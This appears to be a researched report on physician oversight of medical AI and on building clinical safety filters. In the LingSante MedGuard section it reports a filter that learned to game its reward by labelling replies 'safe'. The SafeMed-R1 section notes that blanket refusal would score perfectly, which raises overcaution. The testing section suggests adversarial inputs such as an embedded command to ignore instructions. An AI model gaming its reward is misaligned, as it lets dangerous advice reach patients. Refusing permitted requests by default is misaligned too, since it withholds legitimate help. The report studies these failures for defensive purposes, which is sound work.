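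*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of cells in a tissue sample that were cancerous. The key threshold was 25%. AI advice moved their estimates from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side in 38 of 560 assessments (7%), and from the wrong side to the correct side in 29. On this measure, the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the experts' estimates less accurate.

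### How doctors decide what to believe

None of these doctors accepted everything the AI suggested. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) examines how doctors decide which suggestions to accept. The team built CORA, a system that searches medical texts and answers questions with citations, and tested it with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

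With CORA's help, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Whether they rejected bad advice depended heavily on the citations. When physicians started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 cases if one did.

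These numbers are small, and nobody randomised the citations, so the questions on which a wrong answer looked well supported may have been harder anyway. The result is still concerning, because a careful reviewer should read the sources.

According to the published counts, CORA's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer than they did by using their judgement. They corrected 31 of CORA's wrong answers but replaced 67 of its right answers with wrong ones. CORA's score may be inflated, because the questions came from public tests that the underlying model could have seen in training. With a model from the same family, CORA scored only 62% on open-ended questions based on newer case reports.

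Explanations don't seem to solve the problem either. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy even when they came with visual explanations. It also cites a study in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnosis they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

Doctors can also influence the advice they are supposed to check. If a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis, the AI may repeat it as a second opinion. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight language models. They first gave each model the case alone. Then they added a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and told the model to do its own analysis.

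When the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often on average, partly because they copied it from the list. When the list left it out, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o, an older model, included it 29.8 points less often. The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps. On average, the models repeated 32% of the steps that expert raters thought could kill the patient. GPT-4o repeated 78% of them, while Gemini 3 Pro, at a high reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

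Lopez and colleagues found two partial remedies. They ran each model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, which cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32% to 5%. In the three models they tested with different instructions, signalling that the clinician was unsure recovered the accuracy lost to misleading input. More simply, a doctor who wants an independent opinion can ask for the AI's view before giving their own.

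### What assisted doctors leave out

Planted errors test whether doctors reject bad advice. Doctors also need to recognise good advice, and Wu and colleagues tested both in a randomised study of 101 US generalist physicians. Most worked in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each wrote free-text plans for six of the NOHARM cases, two under each of three conditions, and an automated grader scored the plans against the specialists' ratings. The conditions were:

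- conventional resources, such as internet search and reference works, with no AI tools
- a chat window with GPT-5.4, which in April 2026 was the strongest model on these cases with the study's instructions
- any resource the physician liked, including commercial AI tools for doctors

Every physician worked under all three conditions, with the order balanced across the group, so differences in ability between physicians should largely cancel out. The study produced 606 plans, 202 for each condition.

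Physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources. The gains were modest, partly because many physicians used the AI little. Only 72 of the 101 used the GPT-5.4 chat, on 222 cases, and they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case. Sending more messages wasn't associated with a better score. Plans written with AI outscored plans written without it by a wider margin, but that comparison is less reliable because physicians who chose to use AI may have differed in skill or faced different cases.

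Assisted physicians still scored below many AI systems working alone. Wu and colleagues read the chats and found that physicians had left many of GPT-5.4's appropriate recommendations out of their plans. The physicians' plans also included good ideas that the AI had missed. A plan that combined the physician's own recommendations with all of GPT-5.4's would have outscored both.

This hypothetical plan beat GPT-5.4 "as used", meaning the advice it gave in response to the physicians' often brief questions. The combination might not beat a model that had received the whole case and full instructions. The scoring also favours completeness, because omissions lose so many points. A physician who left out a suggestion to explain warning signs may have thought it too obvious to write down, although the instructions asked for a full plan. Even so, the physicians in this study lost points mainly by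 failing to use good advice, and a safeguard designed to stop bad advice doesn't prevent that.

*AI Consilium* summarises earlier trials that had similar results. In 2024 Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In their 2025 trial, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better than those without it but took longer, and did no better than GPT-4 alone. Everett and colleagues (2026) had the AI give its opinion either before or after the physician's. Both orders improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI alone. Developers have released stronger models since Wu and colleagues ran their study. If doctors use the new ones in the same way, the gap between AI alone and assisted doctors has probably grown.

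### Losing the skill to check

Reviewers might also get worse with time. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and in a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, this raised the share of examinations that detected an adenoma by about eight percentage points.

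*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four centres in Poland introduced it in late 2021. After the introduction, the centres switched the AI on or off according to the date. The same 19 doctors performed all the examinations compared, 795 in the three months before and 648 in the three months after. The share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

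If AI caused that drop, the harm to patients examined without AI was nearly as large as the benefit the trials suggest for patients examined with it. But the evidence that AI caused it is weak. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the patients examined before and after AI was introduced differed in several ways, and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which strongly affects how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. The review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the studies on this question inconsistent and cites a prospective trial that found no change in skill.

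A change in attention seems a more plausible explanation than lost knowledge, because the doctors had 28 years of experience on average and are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Zhou mentions an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marker would be a poor safeguard against growths the AI doesn't mark, even with their medical knowledge intact. The worry is greater for trainees, who might never learn the skill, but the Polish study didn't include any.

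### The argument that review will make care worse

Some critics expect physician review to become harmful. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 JAMA essay, Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who corrects it will lower the quality of care. They apply this to five kinds of cognitive work: gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing treatment and managing chronic disease. They expect autonomous AI to be ready for "some, maybe many" workflows by 2030.

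*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) relies mainly on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding AI to a person improved results on tasks where people alone were better than AI, but on tasks where AI alone was better, adding a person made results worse. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. The essay attributes these results to deskilling and to algorithm aversion, a tendency to overrule a program even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts.

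A better AI makes the reviewer's job harder, as simple arithmetic shows. Suppose a doctor reviews all 1,000 cases an AI has handled, fixing some errors but also changing some right answers to wrong ones. In the middle column below, the doctor fixes 34% of errors and spoils 10% of right answers, which is roughly how the dermatology physicians did with CORA. In the last column, an imaginary, more careful reviewer fixes 50% of errors and spoils 2% of right answers.

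| Right answers from AI alone | After review at the rates seen with CORA | After a more careful review |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 676 | 788 |
| 900 | 844 | 932 |
| 990 | 894 | 975 |

Both reviewers improve a weak AI's answers but make an excellent AI's answers worse, because an excellent AI leaves few errors to fix and many right answers to spoil. When the AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer must fix errors at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil right answers for the review to help. When it is right 99% of the time, the reviewer must fix errors at more than 99 times that rate. In an interview for *Ezekiel Emanuel* (Southwick, 2026), Emanuel made the same point about an AI that is right 99.9% of the time.

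The arithmetic counts all errors equally, though some do more harm than others. A reviewer who changed a few harmless details but stopped one fatal prescription would lower the score but save a patient's life. The arithmetic also assumes that doctors overrule every AI equally often. They might learn to overrule a very good one less often, though they would then probably miss more of its rare mistakes. The essay's conclusion therefore depends on what doctors overrule and when, and designers can influence both.

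It also depends on AI being better, and most of the evidence for that comes from simulations. The essay cites a test in which physicians rated Google's system AMIE above doctors in 159 simulated consultations, and another in which a Microsoft system solved difficult cases about four times as often as physicians, who had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Its best evidence from real care is about a narrower task. In a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. Adjusting a dose towards a measurable target is a natural first use for autonomous AI, but success at it is weak evidence that AI can diagnose chest pain.

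The cardiologist Eric Topol replied that the claim about AI outperforming doctors "remains unproven" in real-world medicine, Southwick reports. The essay largely accepts this and calls for more trials in real clinics, which it says current regulation, liability rules and payment rules discourage. Its conclusion is more cautious than the headlines about it. The prospect of better care from AI alone is "unsettling but seems probable", according to the essay as quoted by epocrates.

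In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji, a NOHARM co-author, raises the broader objection that doing better on measurable steps, such as ordering the recommended tests, doesn't necessarily make patients healthier. Hospitals spent decades on quality improvement before learning this. He cites a trial in Kenya in which AI improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans but didn't significantly change how often treatment failed. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to physician review. Nobody has shown that having a physician approve AI output improves patients' health, and NOHARM's scores for assisted physicians also measure process.

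John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, argued that care is more than a set of cognitive tasks. He told Owens that carrying out a diagnostic test isn't in itself practising medicine, which he called an art. The essay makes its claim only about cognitive work and accepts that surgery and childbirth still need people, so it is compatible with Whyte's view. His point is stronger when the right decision depends on what the patient wants. A doctor who changes an AI's plan because the patient would rather avoid a second operation may score lower on a benchmark while giving better care. But Whyte's point is not a reason for a doctor to double-check a calculation that the AI does better.

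Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Vinod Khosla has investments in OpenAI and in Curai Health, a virtual primary care company that Neal Khosla runs, and both companies stand to gain if AI can treat patients without a doctor's signature. Whyte represents doctors, who could lose work.

### Arranging the check differently

Having a doctor approve every output makes most sense when the doctor is at least as good as the AI at the task, or knows something the AI doesn't, perhaps from examining the patient. The doctor also needs time to form an opinion. Wu and colleagues doubt that case-by-case review can continue as AI produces more recommendations, and expect clinicians to move towards auditing the AI systems instead. Some researchers still hope that people and AI can work together better. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) notes that many participants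 in such studies had never used advanced generative AI, so training might help. However, flawed advice still misled the Pakistani physicians, who had received 20 hours of training.

At Penda Health, a chain of private clinics in and around Nairobi, the AI checks the clinician instead. Patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. A tool called AI Consult uses GPT-4o to review their notes as they type and shows a red alert if it detects a serious problem. The clinician decides how to respond. One clinician, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that without the tool she would have sent one child home. A specialist later confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. In an early study of about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, according to *AI tool cuts diagnostic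 errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds* (Muriuki, 2025).

The randomised trial that Ranji cites, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested whether patients benefited. It assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and analysed the results for 9,347 patients. Within 14 days, treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, or between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, and two weeks may be too short to see the value of catching diseases such as diabetes early.

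The odds that expert reviewers judged a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with the AI tool. An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 cases with red alerts. It considered 92% of the AI's advice safe and appropriate and about 4% unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's decision about how far to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

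Supporters of the JAMA essay could take that as further evidence that people fail to use good advice. But this arrangement has an advantage over having clinicians approve AI output, because if the AI misses a problem, the patient still gets the care the clinician would have given without it, provided the clinician hasn't started relying on the alerts. It also cost only about four US cents per patient, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. It should help most where clinicians have less training or nobody senior to ask, and where alerts are rare and accurate enough that people keep reading them. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the researchers caution that the tool still needs to be evaluated in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

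*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which AI interviews the patient and a doctor oversees the advice. The system, a version of AMIE, takes the patient's history by text chat but must not offer a diagnosis or treatment advice specific to that patient. A separate program checks each reply and removes any such advice. AMIE then drafts a medical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a message to the patient. A primary care physician can read the whole conversation, edit the drafts and approve the message, or ask to speak to the patient instead.

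The team tested this with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. A group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of physicians with less than five years of independent practice did the same job as AMIE under the same rules. Independent physicians rated AMIE above both groups for history taking and for its proposed diagnoses and plans. The decisions that supervising doctors finally approved were also better with AMIE. Supervising AMIE took doctors less time than full consultations had in earlier research.

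The clinicians don't usually interview people by text while withholding all advice, and Vedadi and colleagues say the comparison probably underestimates them. The supervisors may also have made better final decisions because they started from better drafts, without catching any more mistakes. In one case, AMIE's note didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care, the kind of omission a reviewer easily misses in a well-written draft.

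*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real care of a chatbot that collected information before patients saw a specialist. The researchers couldn't reliably tell which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help, and took this as evidence that those doctors hadn't simply adopted its assessments. But the notes would also look alike if the doctors had mostly ignored the chatbot.

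Separating the interview from the advice should work well for problems that can wait a few hours and depend on a thorough history. It would be dangerous for the woman with chest pain on Saturday evening, because a ban on individual advice, if applied strictly, would stop the AI from telling her to call an ambulance, and a doctor's approval on Monday would come too late. A service open to the public would need an exception for emergencies, and clinicians would have to define it.

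The remaining option is to have one AI review another. Wu and colleagues tried three versions on the NOHARM cases: a model revised its own answer, a second model revised the first one's answer, or one model combined several independent answers. Some combinations reduced potential harm, but the results depended on having a strong model do the final review, and a badly chosen combination could do worse than one good model. Review by a different model beat self-review by 2.6 percentage points on average. Models from different companies probably make somewhat different mistakes, so one can catch what another misses. Such review is quick enough to cover every answer, but it offers little protection against errors that all the models share, and Wu and colleagues tested it only on written cases.

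An AI reviewer can also show a doctor which outputs to check closely. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three models of other families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial can't separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the benchmark figure. If the light caused most of the improvement, it would suit clinics where doctors have time to check only a few outputs closely.

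When someone uses a chatbot at home, no doctor checks its replies. A second model could still check whether a reply about chest tightness mentions calling an ambulance, and add that advice if it's missing before the user reads the reply. It couldn't supply facts the user hasn't mentioned, such as which medicines they take, unless its designers had it prompt the first model to ask.

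## What does building a safeguard take, and which parts can clinicians do?

A filter that flags messages about medical emergencies is one of the simpler safeguards for medical AI, because it only has to answer one yes-or-no question. It could screen what people type into a chatbot, or the inbox of a clinic with no weekend staff. Building one still takes about eight steps, from naming the harm to monitoring the finished filter, and very few people know enough to do all of them.

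### From a worry to labelled examples

"Emergency messages get missed" is too vague a description to build a filter from. A nurse who has worked on a triage line could be more specific, because she knows that people play down their symptoms, ask about something else and mention the dangerous part last. A woman with a tight chest, for example, might ask about acid reflux. Without the nurse, an engineer might start with messages that contain the words "heart attack", but the people who write those need the filter least because they already suspect what is wrong. The engineer contributes by asking what the filter could change. If a flagged message sits unread until Monday, the filter achieves nothing, and the clinic would do better to staff the inbox.

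The team then needs a definition that two people can apply to the same message with the same result. *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026), a benchmark of patients' messages, gives the models it tests such a definition of urgency. Under this definition, urgency depends on medical content, not tone. It may be lower if a doctor has very recently seen the patient about the same problem. A severe chronic illness can be less urgent than a milder problem that has just begun, and two people with the same symptoms can differ in urgency because of their age or earlier diagnoses.

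A doctor could improve these rules, because tone is sometimes a symptom, as when a message sounds suicidal, and anxious people also have heart attacks. An engineer would notice that the rules about recent appointments and earlier diagnoses work only if the filter can read the patient's record. A clinic can usually provide the record, but a public chatbot often has no access to it. The team must then either change the definition or have the chatbot ask the patient for this information.

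Next, people apply the definition to real messages. At Kaiser Permanente, a large US health system, triage nurses and physicians in Northern California helped label about 20,000 messages, which programmers used to train a sorting tool. In *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, five neurologists labelled 503 messages from an epilepsy clinic, following a written procedure that also asked how confident they were. In *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three physicians independently labelled 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. They recorded whether each message described a hazard, what kind, and what should happen next, on a scale from self-care to emergency services. A majority vote settled most disagreements, and a senior physician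 settled the rest.

Clinicians can label messages, but choosing which ones to label is a statistical problem. If one message in 1,000 is an emergency, a random sample of 20,000 will contain about 20 emergencies, too few to train a filter. Someone has to search for likely emergencies, and then remember that the training examples no longer resemble the inbox. The team also has to hold back some messages for testing. If a doctor adjusted a filter until it did well on every available message, there would be none left to show how it would do on new ones. Basu and colleagues trained their own classifiers on 570 messages, set thresholds on another 710, and used the 2,000 only for the final test.

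### Choosing how many false alarms to accept

A classifier is a program that sorts things into groups. For this job it could be a list of warning phrases, a small statistical model trained on the labels, or a large language model with written instructions. Clinicians contribute less to building the classifier than to any other step, although a doctor can write the instructions for a language model in an afternoon. The engineer knows which kind is fast and cheap enough for the traffic, and whether a simpler one would work as well.

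Most classifiers can give each message a score, and the filter flags messages that score above a threshold the team chooses. Sensitivity is the share of emergencies the filter flags, and specificity is the share of other messages it doesn't flag. Suppose a service receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are emergencies, and the team is choosing between two thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
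|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| Specificity | 98% | 99.8% |
| Emergencies caught | 95 | 80 |
| Emergencies missed | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms | 1,998 | about 200 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 4.5% | 29% |

Even with a specificity of 98%, about 2,000 of the 99,900 harmless messages trigger false alarms. The lower threshold catches 15 more emergencies but produces about 1,800 more false alarms, or 120 for each extra emergency. If a nurse needs two minutes to deal with each alarm, finding each extra emergency takes four hours of nursing time.

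Whether that is worth it is mainly a clinical question. It depends on how much harm a delay does, what the nurses would otherwise be doing, and whether people who see 21 false alarms for every real one will keep reading carefully. Managers also have a say, because they pay the nurses. Engineers determine which combinations of sensitivity and specificity are available. Better data or a better model might give the same service 95% sensitivity and 99.8% specificity, which would remove most of the dilemma.

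An engineer choosing the threshold alone might pick the higher one because it is more accurate, classifying 99.8% of messages correctly compared with 98.0% for the lower one. But a filter that never raises an alarm classifies 99.9% correctly and misses every emergency. A clinician choosing alone might insist on catching every emergency, which usually requires flagging almost every message.

Kaiser Permanente's doctors in Southern California faced this choice with their own message-sorting tool. According to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*, they set it to tolerate more false alarms for serious symptoms such as shortness of breath, and accepted lower scores on the conventional measures. That decision required someone who understood how a late reply could harm a breathless patient, and someone who knew which setting to change.

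### Testing the filter and putting it to work

Testing a filter on invented messages can be badly misleading. Basu and colleagues compared 2,000 real messages with 41 scenarios scripted by physicians. The real messages had a lower reading level, and 59% contained colloquialisms, compared with 20% of the scripted ones. Hazards made up 66% of the scripted set but only 8% of the real messages. The proportion of hazards alone changes how good a filter looks. With 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity, about 99% of a filter's alarms would be real in the scripted set, compared with 4.5% in the imaginary service above. Clinicians naturally write test cases about interesting patients, so they need a statistician to remind them how rare those patients are.

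The researchers tested simple rules, trained classifiers and three leading language models of the time, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the real messages, no tool or combination reached 80% on both sensitivity and specificity, their benchmark for working without a clinician. The single tool with the best balance between the two caught 59% of hazards and correctly cleared 59% of harmless messages.

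Two arrangements met a lower target, set for filters whose flagged messages are then reviewed by clinicians. One of them caught 94% of hazards but flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages. Flagging 878 at random would have caught about 88%, so the filter did only slightly better than random selection and would leave clinicians reading nearly every message. The task was probably harder than spotting heart attacks, because the messages were often short and the hazards included behavioural health and substance use as well as immediate emergencies.

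Teams should also try to fool the filter. A clinician can write messages that hide an emergency inside an ordinary question, or describe a stroke as "my arm's gone to sleep". An engineer can add misspellings, split the message in two, or add a command for the model to ignore its instructions. Clinicians and statisticians will also read the results differently. In *Graph-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Postoperative Patient Question Answering*, a system that answers patients' questions after surgery handled 12 of 14 life-threatening messages correctly. A statistician would point out that, with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 60% to 96%. A doctor would look at the two misses, which were a hot, swollen, painful leg and a sudden loss of feeling in an arm. The first suggests a blood clot that could travel to the lungs, and the second could be a stroke.

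The filter then has to work inside a product, which is mostly engineering. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a system for testing AI that handles patients' messages. It removes names and dates before the text reaches the model, keeps the test separate from live medical records, and retries up to three times when the model's provider refuses a request because of heavy traffic. Processing a message took about five seconds and cost at most about 4.4 US cents, by the developers' estimate. A doctor building alone could easily overlook the refused requests. If a live filter's last attempt fails and the software passes the message on anyway, any emergency in it goes through unscreened. An engineer knows that the last attempt will sometimes fail, and a clinician can specify that a nurse must see every message the filter couldn't read.

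What happens after an alarm matters as much. In Southern California, the time to answer high-urgency messages fell from 22 hours to five. The tool was used alongside a new central team of clinicians who answer messages, and the team may account for some of the improvement. Five hours is a great improvement for a worsening infection but too long for a possible heart attack, for which the product would have to immediately show advice to call an ambulance.

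Once the filter is running, nurses see its false alarms and can easily count them, but the emergencies it misses are very hard to find. At the lower threshold, the 97,907 messages without an alarm contain five emergencies, so a nurse checking them at random would have to read almost 20,000 to find one. A clinician would know that missed emergencies turn up in hospital admissions a day or two later, and an engineer can link those admissions to the earlier messages. Without that link, a clinic could run a failing filter for years without noticing.

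### SafeMed-R1: 160 doctors and one model

Two recent Chinese projects used clinicians in very different ways. In *SafeMed-R1*, Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026) tried to make a medical language model safer by training it on material that doctors had checked. They began with Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and 362,130 exam-style questions, each with an answer and a written chain of reasoning. Over two months, 160 paid physicians from 14 specialties checked the answers, scored the reasoning on five qualities, such as medical correctness and clinical usefulness, and rewrote or discarded what fell short. Another model also tried each question up to five times, and the 6.4% of questions it failed every time went to an expert panel.

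The doctors kept 311,088 items. At least two clinicians approved each one, or about 3,900 approvals per physician and roughly 90 every working day. That pace leaves little time to follow an argument closely, and 47% of the reviewers were in their first two years of residency. The people who analyse the scores can also easily misread what the graders meant. About 94% of items scored 1 for the structure of their reasoning, which Ding and colleagues treat as a weakness the doctors uncovered, but their published scoring guide defines 1 as the top mark for that quality.

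Training had two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate the checked reasoning and other examples about safety and ethics. In the second, it practised on about 10,000 hostile or improper requests, such as demands for a prescription or for a treatment that breaks medical guidelines. It wrote several answers to each request, a second model scored them against criteria from medical ethics, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. The scoring instructions published with these requests include the AMA's principles of medical ethics, which doctors wrote for doctors.

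| | Medical exams | Safety test | Ethics test | Harmfulness under misuse (1 is safest, 5 is worst) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.7 | 65.3 | 64.7 | 1.33 |
| After fine-tuning | 78.3 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 1.18 |
| After practice on hostile requests | 79.6 | 81.3 | 80.7 | 1.10 |

Most of the improvement on the safety and ethics tests came from the first stage. The tests cover the same nine areas of safety and 11 areas of ethics as the training examples, so the model may have improved less on problems outside them. The doctors left 81% of the items unchanged. It also isn't clear how much their checking contributed, because Ding and colleagues didn't train a comparison model on the unchecked versions.

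SafeMed-R1's exam scores rose slightly after safety training, so the model didn't lose medical knowledge. It's harder to tell whether the training made it less useful. A clear refusal gets the best possible score on the harmfulness scale, a 1, so a model that refused every request would score perfectly. Testing whether SafeMed-R1 had become too cautious would require harmless questions that sound alarming, such as a carer asking how much morphine is too much, and Ding and colleagues report no such test. In a small, somewhat reassuring comparison on 30 cases with a hidden medication danger, two senior clinicians and a pharmacist rated the model's answers more useful than those of junior doctors. But they didn't rate the original model's answers, so we can't tell from this comparison what the training changed.

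### LingSante MedGuard: models teach, doctors spot-check

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report*, built a separate filter that reads another model's medical reply and labels it safe or unsafe, with a reason. It covers three kinds of risk: harm to the patient, breaches of law or professional rules, and breaches of ethics. Experts assessed the list of risks, and medical specialists developed the safety rules that part of the system learned to apply. Most of the training examples came from other AI models, including 18,000 examples of medical calculations that one model both produced and checked. Licensed physicians then checked 500 randomly chosen test labels for each kind of risk and judged 96.0% to 99.2% of them correct.

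The engineers first trained seven "teacher" models. One made overall judgements, and the others specialised in tasks such as applying rules, checking calculations, looking up evidence and finding the exact sentence that contains an error. A single "student" model then learned from all seven. It first imitated the teachers' answers. Later it generated its own, and the teacher for that task scored them piece by piece. The finished student doesn't need the teachers, which makes it cheaper to run than seven models.

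The team tested it on 7,294 pairs of replies, each with one safe and one unsafe reply to the same question, and scored it with F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of alarms that are correct. The largest version averaged 87.4 out of 100, up from 78.7 for the model it was built on. Claude Fable 5, a much more general model, scored 84.8. On the text-only tests, the largest version scored 86.5, while four filters designed for general content scored between 54 and 65, so medical training helped.

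It helped much less with medicines. The largest version scored 59.1 at recognising dangerous drug interactions and 63.1 at recognising drugs that were wrong for the patient, where guessing would score about 50. Part of the problem may be that the team labelled every recorded interaction in the training data as unsafe, whether it was major, moderate or minor. Doctors knowingly prescribe many combinations with minor interactions, so a filter that learned this rule perfectly would interrupt them constantly. A practising pharmacist could have pointed this out before training began.

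A different fault took an engineer to diagnose and fix. When the team tried a version of reinforcement learning, the filter learned to lean towards "safe" because this earned rewards. The smallest filter's score on drug interactions fell from 57.2 to 14.6. A clinician would soon have noticed that the filter was letting dangerous replies through, but wouldn't have known that the rewards were the cause or that having the teachers do the marking would avoid the problem.

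Li and colleagues don't report how often the finished filter would block good replies in ordinary use. Half the replies in their test were unsafe, a far higher share than a decent chatbot should produce. Their results for one of the specialist teachers, which had to recognise when a patient's record didn't support a reliable calculation, suggest how common false alarms could be. The largest version flagged 94% of those cases, but by a rough calculation from its published scores it also flagged about 30% of the sound ones. If only one case in 100 were faulty, about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

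The two projects suggest that doctors' time is most useful on decisions where one mistake would affect many examples. A random check of 500 labels is enough to estimate how many are wrong, and it takes a tiny fraction of the hours that 160 doctors spent on SafeMed-R1. But checking labels can't show that the rule used to produce them was poor. Spending an hour with a pharmacist to define a dangerous interaction might have improved LingSante MedGuard more than checking another thousand examples.

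### Teaching doctors, or hiring people who know both fields

Medical bodies mostly propose to narrow the gap through education. In November 2025, the AMA's delegates adopted a policy to support model learning objectives and teaching materials on AI (Henry, 2025, *Boost health AI training across medical education continuum*). They also directed the AMA to support courses for practising doctors and to press for money to train teachers and evaluate the results. The AMA already offers a free seven-part series on AI, including modules on its use in diagnosis and its ethical and legal problems.

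Such courses could teach doctors to ask for a filter's sensitivity and specificity, and to be suspicious if the seller tested it on a set where half the cases were emergencies. That would make them better buyers and hospital committee members, but it wouldn't enable them to build a filter. Even teaching them to evaluate filters may be hard, since planted errors misled the AI-trained physicians in Pakistan.

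A few doctors go much further and specialise in clinical informatics, the use of data and computing in health care. It has been a recognised medical subspecialty in the United States since 2011, and doctors now usually enter it through a two-year fellowship. These specialists know, for example, that the "recent appointment" rule depends on a field in the record that some clinics fill in days late. Most don't train language models, but they can tell an engineer what the data mean and tell a colleague why a request won't work. There are far too few for every clinic to have one.

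For most organisations, a mixed team is more practical. Kaiser Permanente Northern California added its tool to the electronic health record for adult and family medicine in May 2022, and researchers later analysed 4.7 million messages from five months of its use. Nurses and physicians supplied the labels, while programmers built the model and connected it to the record. This shows that a mixed team can build a tool that works at scale, but not how much worse engineers alone would have done. The project also required a health system large enough to employ its own programmers.

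### Doctors who build their own software

Since 2025, doctors without a programmer have also been able to build software by "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write the code. Blashki (2025), in *I'm a GP who's built 10 apps*, describes making ten working apps this way with no background in app development. Healthy Debate (2025) lists tools other clinicians have made, including calculators for gradually reducing a dose of prednisone, a steroid, and simulators that show how insulin affects blood sugar.

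The case for vibe coding by clinicians is that they know about hundreds of small problems that no company will find profitable to solve. Ong, Livingstone and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe coding for clinicians*, a review by clinicians who adopted the method early, give the example of a web page that turns a patient's several post-operative prescriptions into a personal schedule. A rough working version also exposes problems that a drawing can't, such as a button that nobody finds. The doctor can then take the partly tested idea to a professional developer.

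Ong and colleagues warn that a language model can produce tangled code that works now but that nobody can safely change later, and that a beginner can't notice the problem. They recommend learning the basics of programming, saving each version, and testing unusual inputs. They also propose matching the checks to the risk. A doctor's own testing is enough for a personal tool that uses no patient data and doesn't affect clinical decisions. A scheduling tool for a department needs a second person to review its logic, a named person to maintain it, and a discussion with the IT team. They conclude that nobody should use vibe coding alone, without technical knowledge or help, for anything whose failure could hurt a patient.

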